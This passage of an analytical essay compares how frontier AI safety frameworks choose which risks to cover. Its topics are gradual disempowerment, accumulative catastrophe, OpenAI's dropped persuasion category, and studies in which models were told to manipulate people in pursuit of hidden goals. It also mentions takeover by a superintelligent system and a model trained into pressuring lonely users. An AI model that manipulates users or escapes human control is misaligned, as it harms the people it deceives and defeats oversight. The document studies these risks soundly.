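A separate release check for ordinary harms would satisfy some critics of the narrow frameworks, but others want to change the frameworks themselves. Some researchers think a catastrophe could result from the harms that developers now leave to other teams. Others want the harms people already suffer to go through the same process as the risks from biological weapons, whether or not they lead to a disaster. A few developers have chosen a different scope for their own frameworks.

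### How small harms could add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe occurs when many smaller disruptions weaken the economy, governments and public trust until society can no longer survive a shock it could once have absorbed.

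A superintelligence would reach into every important system at once, and each resource it gained would make it harder to stop. In the accumulative case, by contrast, many unrelated AI systems each damage one part of society. Damage to one part then worsens the damage to others, and people gradually lose the ability to repair any of it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Governments spy on citizens who no longer trust them, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

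OpenAI's framework covers the cyberattack in this story but hardly any of the earlier damage that made the attack so destructive. Preventing it would help, but in a society this fragile, another shock might have the same effect.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic example shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that recovery would be impossible. The world did recover from COVID-19.

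Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the model is complex but thinks the world is too, and proposes monitoring for early warning signs and testing the idea with simulations. Kasirzadeh leaves open, in a footnote, where the critical threshold would lie, so a company that wanted to act on the theory would not know how much disinformation or unemployment is too much.

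### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no final shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state shape people's lives, and for the most part they produce roughly what people want.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
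3. If AI takes over that work, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one stops serving people, it can drag the others with it.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people lose the power to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

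The argument depends mostly on the second step. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies grow coffee for people because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Governments similarly need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position.

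Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing those companies to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because people would then rely on the state for their living just when the state had stopped relying on them. The danger is real, but the comparison with oil states doesn't prove that it would happen. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, so governments can have other reasons to answer to their citizens.

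People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence. They suggest starting by measuring, for example, AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

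*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both theories, observes that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. That is a fair description of recent years, but it is less clear that institutions would adapt as little as the theories suppose as AI improves.

### Why slow catastrophes fail OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's fifth condition is that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. These catastrophes are slow, but they meet the condition because an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent loss of human influence is irremediable by definition.

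The catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes fails OpenAI's criteria mainly because OpenAI couldn't measure it. A model writes equally good propaganda whether or not people trust their institutions, but the propaganda does much more damage when that trust is already gone. The danger depends on how many people use the model, what other companies' models are doing and how fragile society has become, none of which OpenAI could learn by testing one model before release. Most of the smaller disruptions, taken one at a time, would also not be severe enough or could still be put right.

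Gradual disempowerment is just as hard to measure in a single model. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may live comfortably while losing control over the economy and the state. Relative disempowerment could happen without any deaths and during rapid economic growth, so it would also fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk fits both kinds better because it includes the destabilisation of global systems, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds would detect either kind.

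Developers' best reply is that the remedy lies mostly with society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces how job losses might lead to gradual loss of control. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs. If OpenAI refused to sell an insurer a model that could replace 1,000 claims handlers, the insurer could buy one from a competitor.

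Kasirzadeh's proposals largely support this reply. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. A company's release policy could not do this. But Kasirzadeh also objects that developers handle social harms and catastrophic risks under separate frameworks, so nobody looks for connections between the two. Developers could fix that without adding thresholds, for example by having their trust-and-safety teams report to the people who assess catastrophic risk. Developers could also publish what they know about how customers use their models to replace workers, which outsiders would struggle to find out.

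### Equal treatment for present harms

The case for including present harms holds even if they never lead to a catastrophe. People already lose jobs to biased software and savings to fraud, while no one has yet used a chatbot to start a pandemic. Developers have also used frontier safety frameworks to set out what can stop a release, and the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o had no such rule to cite.

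Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make detailed demands of this kind in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Most of the six researchers work at universities, and one is also affiliated with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington. They want OpenAI to prioritise many more risks for evaluation and to revise its criteria, which require a risk to be measurable, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. They argue that a harm can be severe without meeting these conditions. They also ask for a lower threshold for safeguards, less power for the CEO to decide alone, and guaranteed time, resources and independence for the Safety Advisory Group.

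Three of OpenAI's five criteria have nothing to do with how bad a harm is. OpenAI uses them to pick out the harms for which it thinks advance testing is possible and necessary.

### What the affordance study counted

Coggins and colleagues based these demands on an affordance analysis, a method for working out what an object makes it possible for people to do. A football makes a game possible, for instance, but only if someone finds the ball and knows how to play. The researchers classified each provision of OpenAI's framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action.

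To see which dangers the framework covers, they compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 types. The table gives their results, with the type names shortened.

| Domain | Framework requests some evaluation | Framework requests some research | Framework only allows evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | None | None | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
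| Privacy and security | None | None | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | None | None | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | None | Disinformation and surveillance; fraud and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | None | None | Overreliance; loss of human autonomy |
| Society and environment | Governance failure | Competition between developers | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; environmental harm |
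| AI system safety | Dangerous capabilities | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of robustness | Lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from multiple agents |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 18 |

Under the framework, OpenAI is therefore meant to evaluate some of the risks in 3 of the 24 types. Coggins and colleagues describe the other 21 as deprioritised, although OpenAI plans research on 3 of those. On their reading, the framework doesn't strictly require OpenAI to evaluate any risks, because the CEO can bypass the process and the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file".

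That last finding would apply to any voluntary policy, however many harms it listed. If OpenAI added the other 21 types, its framework would still guarantee nothing about them. The finding is a good argument for regulation, which Coggins and colleagues also favour, but it has little bearing on scope.

The count of 3 out of 24 does concern scope, but it depends heavily on how the repository divides up the risks. Chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks all fall under one type, so two of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories together count as one. The third, AI self-improvement, counts twice, under governance failure and under dangerous capabilities. The same framework would look broader if each kind of weapon had its own type. Some types, such as environmental harm, also have little to do with what a model can do, so a capability test would be the wrong tool for them.

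The count is a fair measure of how little OpenAI's framework covers, but it doesn't measure how well OpenAI handles other risks. A safety document written for a narrow purpose would score badly against a list of everything that can go wrong. OpenAI presents the framework as one part of its safety work, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for fairness, hallucinations and deception, among other things.

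Coggins and colleagues have a stronger point about gaps within the types of risk that OpenAI covers. The framework doesn't call for evaluating or researching whether models could help people develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives. OpenAI might have good reasons for leaving these weapons out, but they are within the purpose of a policy about mass casualties.

The developers' best reply on present harms is that wider coverage would dilute attention. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors all separate manageable risks from those that require exceptional precautions. If the Safety Advisory Group spent two hours per release on each of its three areas, its review would take six hours. Reviewing 24 areas at the same rate would take 48 hours, more than a normal working week. The group would have to rush its reviews, delegate them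 or delay every release.

Developers could also argue that nobody agrees on how much of an ordinary harm should stop a release, which is true of overreliance on chatbots but less so of discrimination. In 1978 American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring, under which they treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If a tool recommended 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 equally qualified women, it would fail, because the women's rate is 70% of the men's. A developer could run such a test on a general-purpose model, although a pass would be weak evidence of how the model treats people in lending, housing or its many other uses.

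### Frameworks with a different scope

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but a minority already extend to unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation.

Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, gives four examples of harms in its framework: discriminatory outputs, insecure code, child sexual abuse material and malware. For a tool that summarises CVs for hiring managers, it rates both the likelihood and the severity of discrimination as high. It considers child sexual abuse material even more severe but unlikely in an office, where employers usually control how staff use their software.

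Cohere says it focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". OpenAI also wants risks that it can measure, yet the two companies' lists share little beyond cybercrime. Cohere argues that research on catastrophic risks is immature, and that studies of biological weapons had looked only at access to information and had not systematically compared language models with the internet. That was a reasonable complaint in February 2025. It is now much weaker for cyberattacks, because OpenAI has rated a model Critical and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems.

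Cohere's choice also suits its customers, who must obey employment and privacy law and seldom offer its models to the public as a general chatbot. Cohere says the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. Its list is therefore a better guide for other companies that sell to businesses than for OpenAI.

Cohere has also published a release rule that applies to ordinary harms, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have done. Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show no significant decline from the previous version, and its chief scientist makes the final decision. But the previous version might have been unsafe too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says a framework should justify how a company's practices keep risk at an acceptable level, whereas Cohere's rule shows only that the risk has not grown much. Small declines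 could therefore add up over several versions, which a fixed baseline like OpenAI's would prevent.

NVIDIA lists "at-scale discrimination" among the four main hazards of frontier models, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, explain that NVIDIA derives its principles from human rights and the law, which makes discrimination a natural inclusion. They score each hazard from 1 to 64 with a formula:

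Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

NVIDIA's method can rank an everyday harm above a catastrophe. A biased hiring tool whose effects are frequent (4), permanent (2), gradual (0.5), hard to detect (1) and uniform (1) scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20. A very improbable attack (1) whose effects are permanent (2), instantaneous (2), hard to detect (1) and random (2) scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 12. The method also gives slow harms lower scores, since the hiring tool would score 32 if its effects were instantaneous.

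However, the formula leaves out how many people are hurt. NVIDIA's example of a completed assessment also gives disinformation a score of 49, which no combination of the permitted values can produce. NVIDIA says it is not currently developing frontier models, so including discrimination has not yet forced it to delay one.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, comes closest to covering slow catastrophes. It covers misuse, accidents in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks, which arise when AI doesn't fit existing social and economic institutions. Its definition of loss of control includes a gradual reduction in human oversight. It is this broad because it sorts risks by their source: malicious people, the model itself, human or model error, or a mismatch between technology and institutions. Developers who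 start from a list of dangerous abilities are unlikely to consider the last of these.

The laboratory's tests cover less than its risk categories do. It tests seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical knowledge, persuasion, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by groups of AI agents. No test directly measures infrastructure accidents or a gradual loss of oversight, and only the group fraud tests come close to measuring systemic risk.

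Its firm limits are narrower too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document from Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, reports that version 2.0 sets "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, in areas including cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The companion covers models whose weights anyone can download. It omits loss of control and systemic risks because Tse, Galeev and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes these risks worse. They promise to add them if such evidence appears. This approach resembles OpenAI's requirement that a risk be net new.

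When Tse and colleagues estimate how dangerous a release would be, they consider society's resilience as well as the model's abilities. This approach could help with accumulative risk, because a developer could lower a threshold as society's defences weakened. The developer would first need a way to measure those defences.

Developers with narrow frameworks can fairly reply that listing a harm is much easier than writing a threshold for it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, classifies structural risks to society alongside catastrophic ones, but this classification does not commit anyone to holding back a model. NVIDIA has no frontier model to hold back, and the Shanghai framework's known red lines mostly concern familiar dangers. Cohere's rule is the best counterexample because it makes each launch depend partly on tests for ordinary harms, though it sets no absolute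 limit on them.

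## Manipulation, which developers have classified in different ways

Some developers with a wider scope list large-scale manipulation as a danger. The three companies with the earliest frameworks disagree about including it. OpenAI tracked it and then stopped, Google DeepMind added it five months later, and Anthropic considered it but left it out of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that gets around the person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. A chatbot that uses accurate figures to change someone's mind about a tax is only persuading them, but if it makes up the figures, it is also manipulating them. Most experiments measure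 only whether people changed their minds, so it is often unclear from the results whether the persuasion was manipulative.

### How the category moved in and out of the frameworks

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its risk categories. It rated each category on a scale, quoted by METR, from "low" (not yet a significant problem) to "critical". By spring 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, point out that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above medium risk.

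In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". As examples of its work on such solutions, it cited helping to steer C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where media came from, and supporting state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Records of origin can help people spot fake photographs, but they don't address a chatbot's ability to argue persuasively. For that, OpenAI relied on its Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

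OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. Measurability can hardly have been the only problem, because OpenAI had been rating its models on persuasion and was setting up its Research Categories partly for dangers it could not yet measure rigorously. It included nuclear weapons in those categories but not persuasion. The sentence that excludes persuasion also refers to the definition of severe harm, so OpenAI probably thought manipulation was unlikely to kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but outside the framework. The framework does mention one narrow form of persuasion, "social engineering" (tricking people into giving an attacker access), in its research category for long-range autonomy.

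In a footnote to the March 2025 version of the RSP, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but judged that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Unlike OpenAI, it did not say that the danger was of the wrong kind for its framework. It repeated the footnote word for word in May, and version 3.4 has no threshold for persuasion either.

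In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan said the threshold applied the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

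The April 2026 version keeps this threshold but labels it exploratory, and Google DeepMind warns that it may change substantially because the research is "nascent". The framework still requires a safety case before Google DeepMind releases a model that reaches the threshold to the public.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed that nobody understood the danger of manipulation well. Anthropic took this as a reason to wait, while Google DeepMind wrote a provisional threshold and began testing against it. Waiting avoids adopting a rule that might be badly designed, but a company that has to test against even a rough rule has more reason to fund the research that would improve it.

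Google DeepMind and OpenAI also both consider how quickly a harm would arrive and whether society could respond to it, but they do so at different stages. Google DeepMind writes that harm from manipulation would come more slowly than other harms and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. It therefore accepts lighter security for the model's weights, rather than measures that would greatly slow innovation. OpenAI considers speed and remedies earlier, when it decides whether a danger belongs in the framework at all, so it sets no threshold for a slow harm that people can still remedy.

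OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026 in its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks in the document, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this one. It thinks monitoring after release, rather than testing before it, may be the best way to deal with many of these risks. Anthropic's compliance framework now lists manipulation too. The EU Code requires developers to assess manipulation, so these documents are weak evidence that either company changed its mind.

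The companies also mean different things by "manipulation". Google DeepMind's threshold covers people who change their beliefs while interacting with the model. A forged document that a propagandist writes with a model and posts online would count as manipulation under OpenAI's definition, but would not meet Google DeepMind's threshold. In the RSP, Anthropic discusses manipulation mainly as something a misaligned model might do. It suggests that developers will need evidence that their models lack the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". A company could sensibly set a threshold for one of these dangers and leave another to its monitoring team.

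### Reactions to OpenAI's decision

Most of the experts Goldman and Kahn quote on the removal disliked it. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed OpenAI's openness about its practices, but said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. The "medium" ratings are consistent with her worry, although under version 2 a higher rating alone would no longer have stopped a release.

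Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that the decision ignored context. She said persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, and to people living under authoritarian governments. This is an objection to judging severity by total harm. If a chatbot talked a few hundred vulnerable people into harming themselves, the harm would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe, and a test on ordinary adults might not detect the problem.

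An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle these risks through the terms of service. He said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, and that its dangers are vaguer and more ambivalent than those of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Persuasion can certainly do good as well as harm. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and a chatbot that can do this can probably also lead people to believe them. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, saying that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

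OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal defended the company by telling Axios that the framework exists to focus on catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Her defence addresses the concern that OpenAI had stopped caring about propaganda, but not the view that manipulation could itself be catastrophic.

### Whether manipulation can do enough harm

There is now good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers compared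 the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

To find strong human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

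| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinion by about 13 points, and the researchers estimated that none of the 275 people in these groups did better. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

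Much of this lead came from speed and volume. The AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The AI influenced people's actions as well as their opinions. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

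These results support the argument that the danger is "net new" in OpenAI's sense, because a campaign could probably afford a chatbot for every voter but not a champion debater. They are less informative about manipulation, because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, that can be a legitimate way to change someone's mind, as long as the information is true and the purpose is open.

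They also don't show that the harm would be large enough. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 million people vote in an election, and that 5 in every 100 who talk to a campaign's chatbot switch to its candidate from the main rival. If 1% of voters talk to it, 5,000 people switch, which changes the gap between the candidates by 10,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total. If 30% talk to it, the gap changes by 3% of the total. The effect depends heavily on how many people the chatbot reaches, which the experiments didn't measure because the researchers recruited everyone it talked to.

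A popular assistant could reach people who would never choose to argue with a campaign's chatbot by covertly arguing for one side whenever they brought up a political subject. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments don't show how well this would work, because they measured single conversations about one policy. To find out, researchers would have to follow people through weeks or months of ordinary use.

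Even a small shift in opinion could matter if it happened to every user of such an assistant. But anyone who wanted to cause that shift would have to control the assistant, and most propagandists don't. Those who could are mainly the companies that run such assistants and the governments that can pressure them.

Even a stolen election might not meet OpenAI's definition, because by itself it causes no deaths or financial damage. It fits Anthropic's idea of destabilising global systems better, at least in a powerful country.

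Manipulating people about their health could cause large numbers of deaths more directly. If a campaign persuaded 3 million people to refuse a vaccine that would have saved one in 1,000 of them, 3,000 people would die, which is enough to meet OpenAI's threshold. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the AI in Google DeepMind's experiments was least effective at manipulating people on health topics, which is somewhat reassuring. But those experiments were about dietary supplements, and people may react differently when someone frightens them about their children.

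A large field trial could settle much of the factual disagreement. Researchers would need to follow people who came across a persuasive chatbot in ordinary life and check what they had done months later, using records of turnout, donations or vaccinations instead of a questionnaire. If the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly lasted, and large numbers of people were willing to talk to such chatbots, it would be hard to keep excluding manipulation as insufficiently severe. If the effects faded within weeks, OpenAI's decision would look sound. Developers would still have to decide whether a stolen election should count as a catastrophe when nobody dies, which no trial could settle. OpenAI has not explained its answer.

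### Whether developers can test for it before release

Google DeepMind has gone furthest in trying to evaluate manipulation. When it introduced its manipulation threshold, a representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of evaluations (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Akbulut and colleagues describe how the evaluations work, using Gemini 3 Pro as an example. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India.

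Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges, while others read information cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows how much more effect the model has than biased written information. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, including with money.

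The model could change both beliefs and behaviour. It used manipulative tactics most when the researchers told it to. How often it used them did not reliably predict whether it changed people's minds, so a developer can't just have software count the tactics in a transcript. Results also differed between countries and between topics, and success in one topic did not predict success in another, so a developer that tested its model on British investors would learn little about its effect on Indian patients.

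OpenAI says that it needs automated evaluations that can keep up with more frequent releases, and a persuasion study with thousands of human participants is too slow for that. OpenAI's framework also allows slower, more expensive tests, called deep dives, when the automated results leave doubt. For persuasion, though, OpenAI would first need an automated test good enough to show when a deep dive was worthwhile.

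Researchers also can't ethically test whether a model could talk volunteers into ruining their finances. For this reason, and because small harms to many people might add up, Akbulut and colleagues look for small changes in low-stakes choices. They acknowledge that their measure of success includes people whom the model persuaded honestly. Google DeepMind does not state how big a change counts as "substantial" in its threshold, so even with a precise result, the company would have to judge whether the model had reached the threshold.

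King acknowledges that laboratory results may also not carry over to ordinary life. A test built around a single intense conversation could overstate the effect the same model would have by slipping arguments into everyday chats. Other tests may understate the risk, since a chatbot could have more influence over someone who has confided in it for a year than over a stranger asked about supplements. King says that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to include audio, video and AI agents.

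It is still possible to measure manipulation. Tests for biological weapons are also indirect, because testers don't let volunteers complete a weapon, but they can check steps that an attacker has to get through, such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure. Manipulation has no equivalent list of steps. A propagandist with a large audience may do more damage using a mediocre model than someone with no audience could do using a much better one.

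The claim that developers can test for manipulation would be much stronger if scores from before release predicted models' effects after release. A developer could check this by running studies like Google DeepMind's on several successive models, then measuring how well each one changed people's minds outside the laboratory. If the models with higher scores were also better at this, OpenAI would have little reason to say that testing before release is the wrong way to address manipulation. If the two rankings were unrelated, Google DeepMind could not use its own tests to determine when a model had reached its manipulation threshold.

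### Whether holding a model back would help

OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes most sense for influence operations, the example in its compliance document. OpenAI says its misuse investigations include detecting and disrupting such operations. For example, a government might set up a fake research institute, use a chatbot to forge leaked documents, and invent journalists who offer articles about the documents to real news sites.

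A test of how well the chatbot argues would miss most of this, because the campaign depends on a plausible institution and on editors who accept the articles, and a model doesn't need to be unusually persuasive to forge a memo. As with the fraudster's letter to tenants, the developer has to look at who is using the model and what for. That supports OpenAI's view that monitoring suits influence operations better than a threshold does.

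But a ban may come after some of the damage is done, and closing an account does not retract forged documents that have already spread. OpenAI can also act only against campaigns it detects. It might miss a careful operator, and no developer can monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

A check before release may be the only one a developer can make on those downloaded models. The same is true when the manipulation doesn't come from a customer. If a model had learned in training to pressure lonely users into staying online, there would be no abusive account to ban, just as there was none in the GPT-4o case, and the users might not notice anything to complain about. One version of Akbulut and colleagues' test is a step towards catching this, since it measures how often a model with a goal uses such tactics without being told to.

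A company can also set a threshold for manipulation and still rely on monitoring. Google DeepMind lists monitoring, action against accounts and identity checks among its safeguards for dangerous models. If one of its models reached the manipulation threshold, the company would have to show before release that measures like these worked. OpenAI could keep its view that monitoring is the right tool and still require the same proof, as it already does when it relies on monitoring to stop someone building a biological weapon.

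OpenAI could test its monitors to find out how much a release check would add. It could hire teams to run mock influence campaigns through ChatGPT, using fake outlets that nobody else can see, and record how much material each team produced before losing its accounts. If the monitors caught nearly all the teams early, holding a model back would protect few people. If many teams finished their campaigns undetected, OpenAI would have good reason to improve its monitoring before releasing a more persuasive model.

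## Whether the stated reasons match what the frameworks have done

OpenAI never said which of its five criteria persuasion failed, so outsiders can't check that decision against each criterion. It has explained more of its thinking about other dangers, and readers can use those explanations to see whether it applies the criteria evenly. OpenAI and Anthropic have also had to act on their frameworks since 2025, and what they did is evidence for or against the claim that a short list of risks is easier to keep to.

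### OpenAI's criteria applied to five dangers

The table covers three dangers OpenAI tracks and two it only researches. Entries marked "OpenAI" follow OpenAI's reasoning in version 2 of its framework. Entries marked "Judgement" apply the wording of the criteria where OpenAI has not publicly done so.

| Criterion | Biological and chemical weapons (tracked) | Cyberattack (tracked) | AI self-improvement (tracked) | Nuclear weapons (researched) | Autonomous replication (researched) |
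|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI: yes. A model helps a novice make a known weapon | OpenAI: yes. Someone uses a model to hack military or industrial systems | OpenAI: yes | OpenAI: there are large physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. Judgement: unlikely but possible | OpenAI: the threat model is not yet mature |
| Measurable | OpenAI: yes. Tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon | Judgement: yes. Models can attack test systems | OpenAI: it has separate tests for this. Judgement: they measure research ability, not the harm that might follow | OpenAI: not fully, outside a classified setting | Judgement: partly. A test can show that a model copies itself, but not that it would survive for months |
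| Severe | OpenAI: yes. Possibly millions of deaths | OpenAI: yes. Possibly a catastrophe | OpenAI: yes, but the consequences are hard to predict | OpenAI: yes, and probably worse than radiological weapons | OpenAI: yes, by definition |
| Net new | OpenAI: yes, for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Judgement: yes, if scale and cost count | OpenAI: yes | Judgement: yes for a small group, no for a state with a weapons programme | Judgement: yes. Computer worms copy themselves, but can't plan as a capable model could |
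| Instantaneous or irremediable | Judgement: yes. Victims die quickly, and nobody can recall a contagious pathogen | Judgement: yes. The damage can be immediate, even if engineers can repair it | OpenAI: potentially irremediable | Judgement: yes | Judgement: probably, if nobody can find all the copies |

OpenAI's stated reasons support where it placed biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They also support its placement of nuclear weapons, provided that OpenAI can't test for that risk properly. Autonomous replication is harder to judge. OpenAI says the threat model isn't mature enough for full tracking, which could mean that it can't yet trace a convincing path to severe harm or that it can't build tests based on one.

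OpenAI also defines replication to exclude any route that depends on abilities in a Tracked Category. A model that hacked its way onto new servers, for example, would count under cybersecurity. That leaves a small set of cases, such as a model that spreads by earning money and renting computers, so replication's lower place on the list makes some sense. OpenAI says the likely next step is to make replication a Tracked Category.

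OpenAI is more lenient about self-improvement. It fully tracks this risk even though it acknowledges that the consequences are "hard-to-predict", which sounds much like an immature threat model.

### Why OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement

Until 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered self-improvement, replication and long independent tasks in a single category called Model Autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI split that category into three and fully tracked only self-improvement.

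A model reaches High in this area if its effect, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can do research better than human scientists, or if for several months it helps OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

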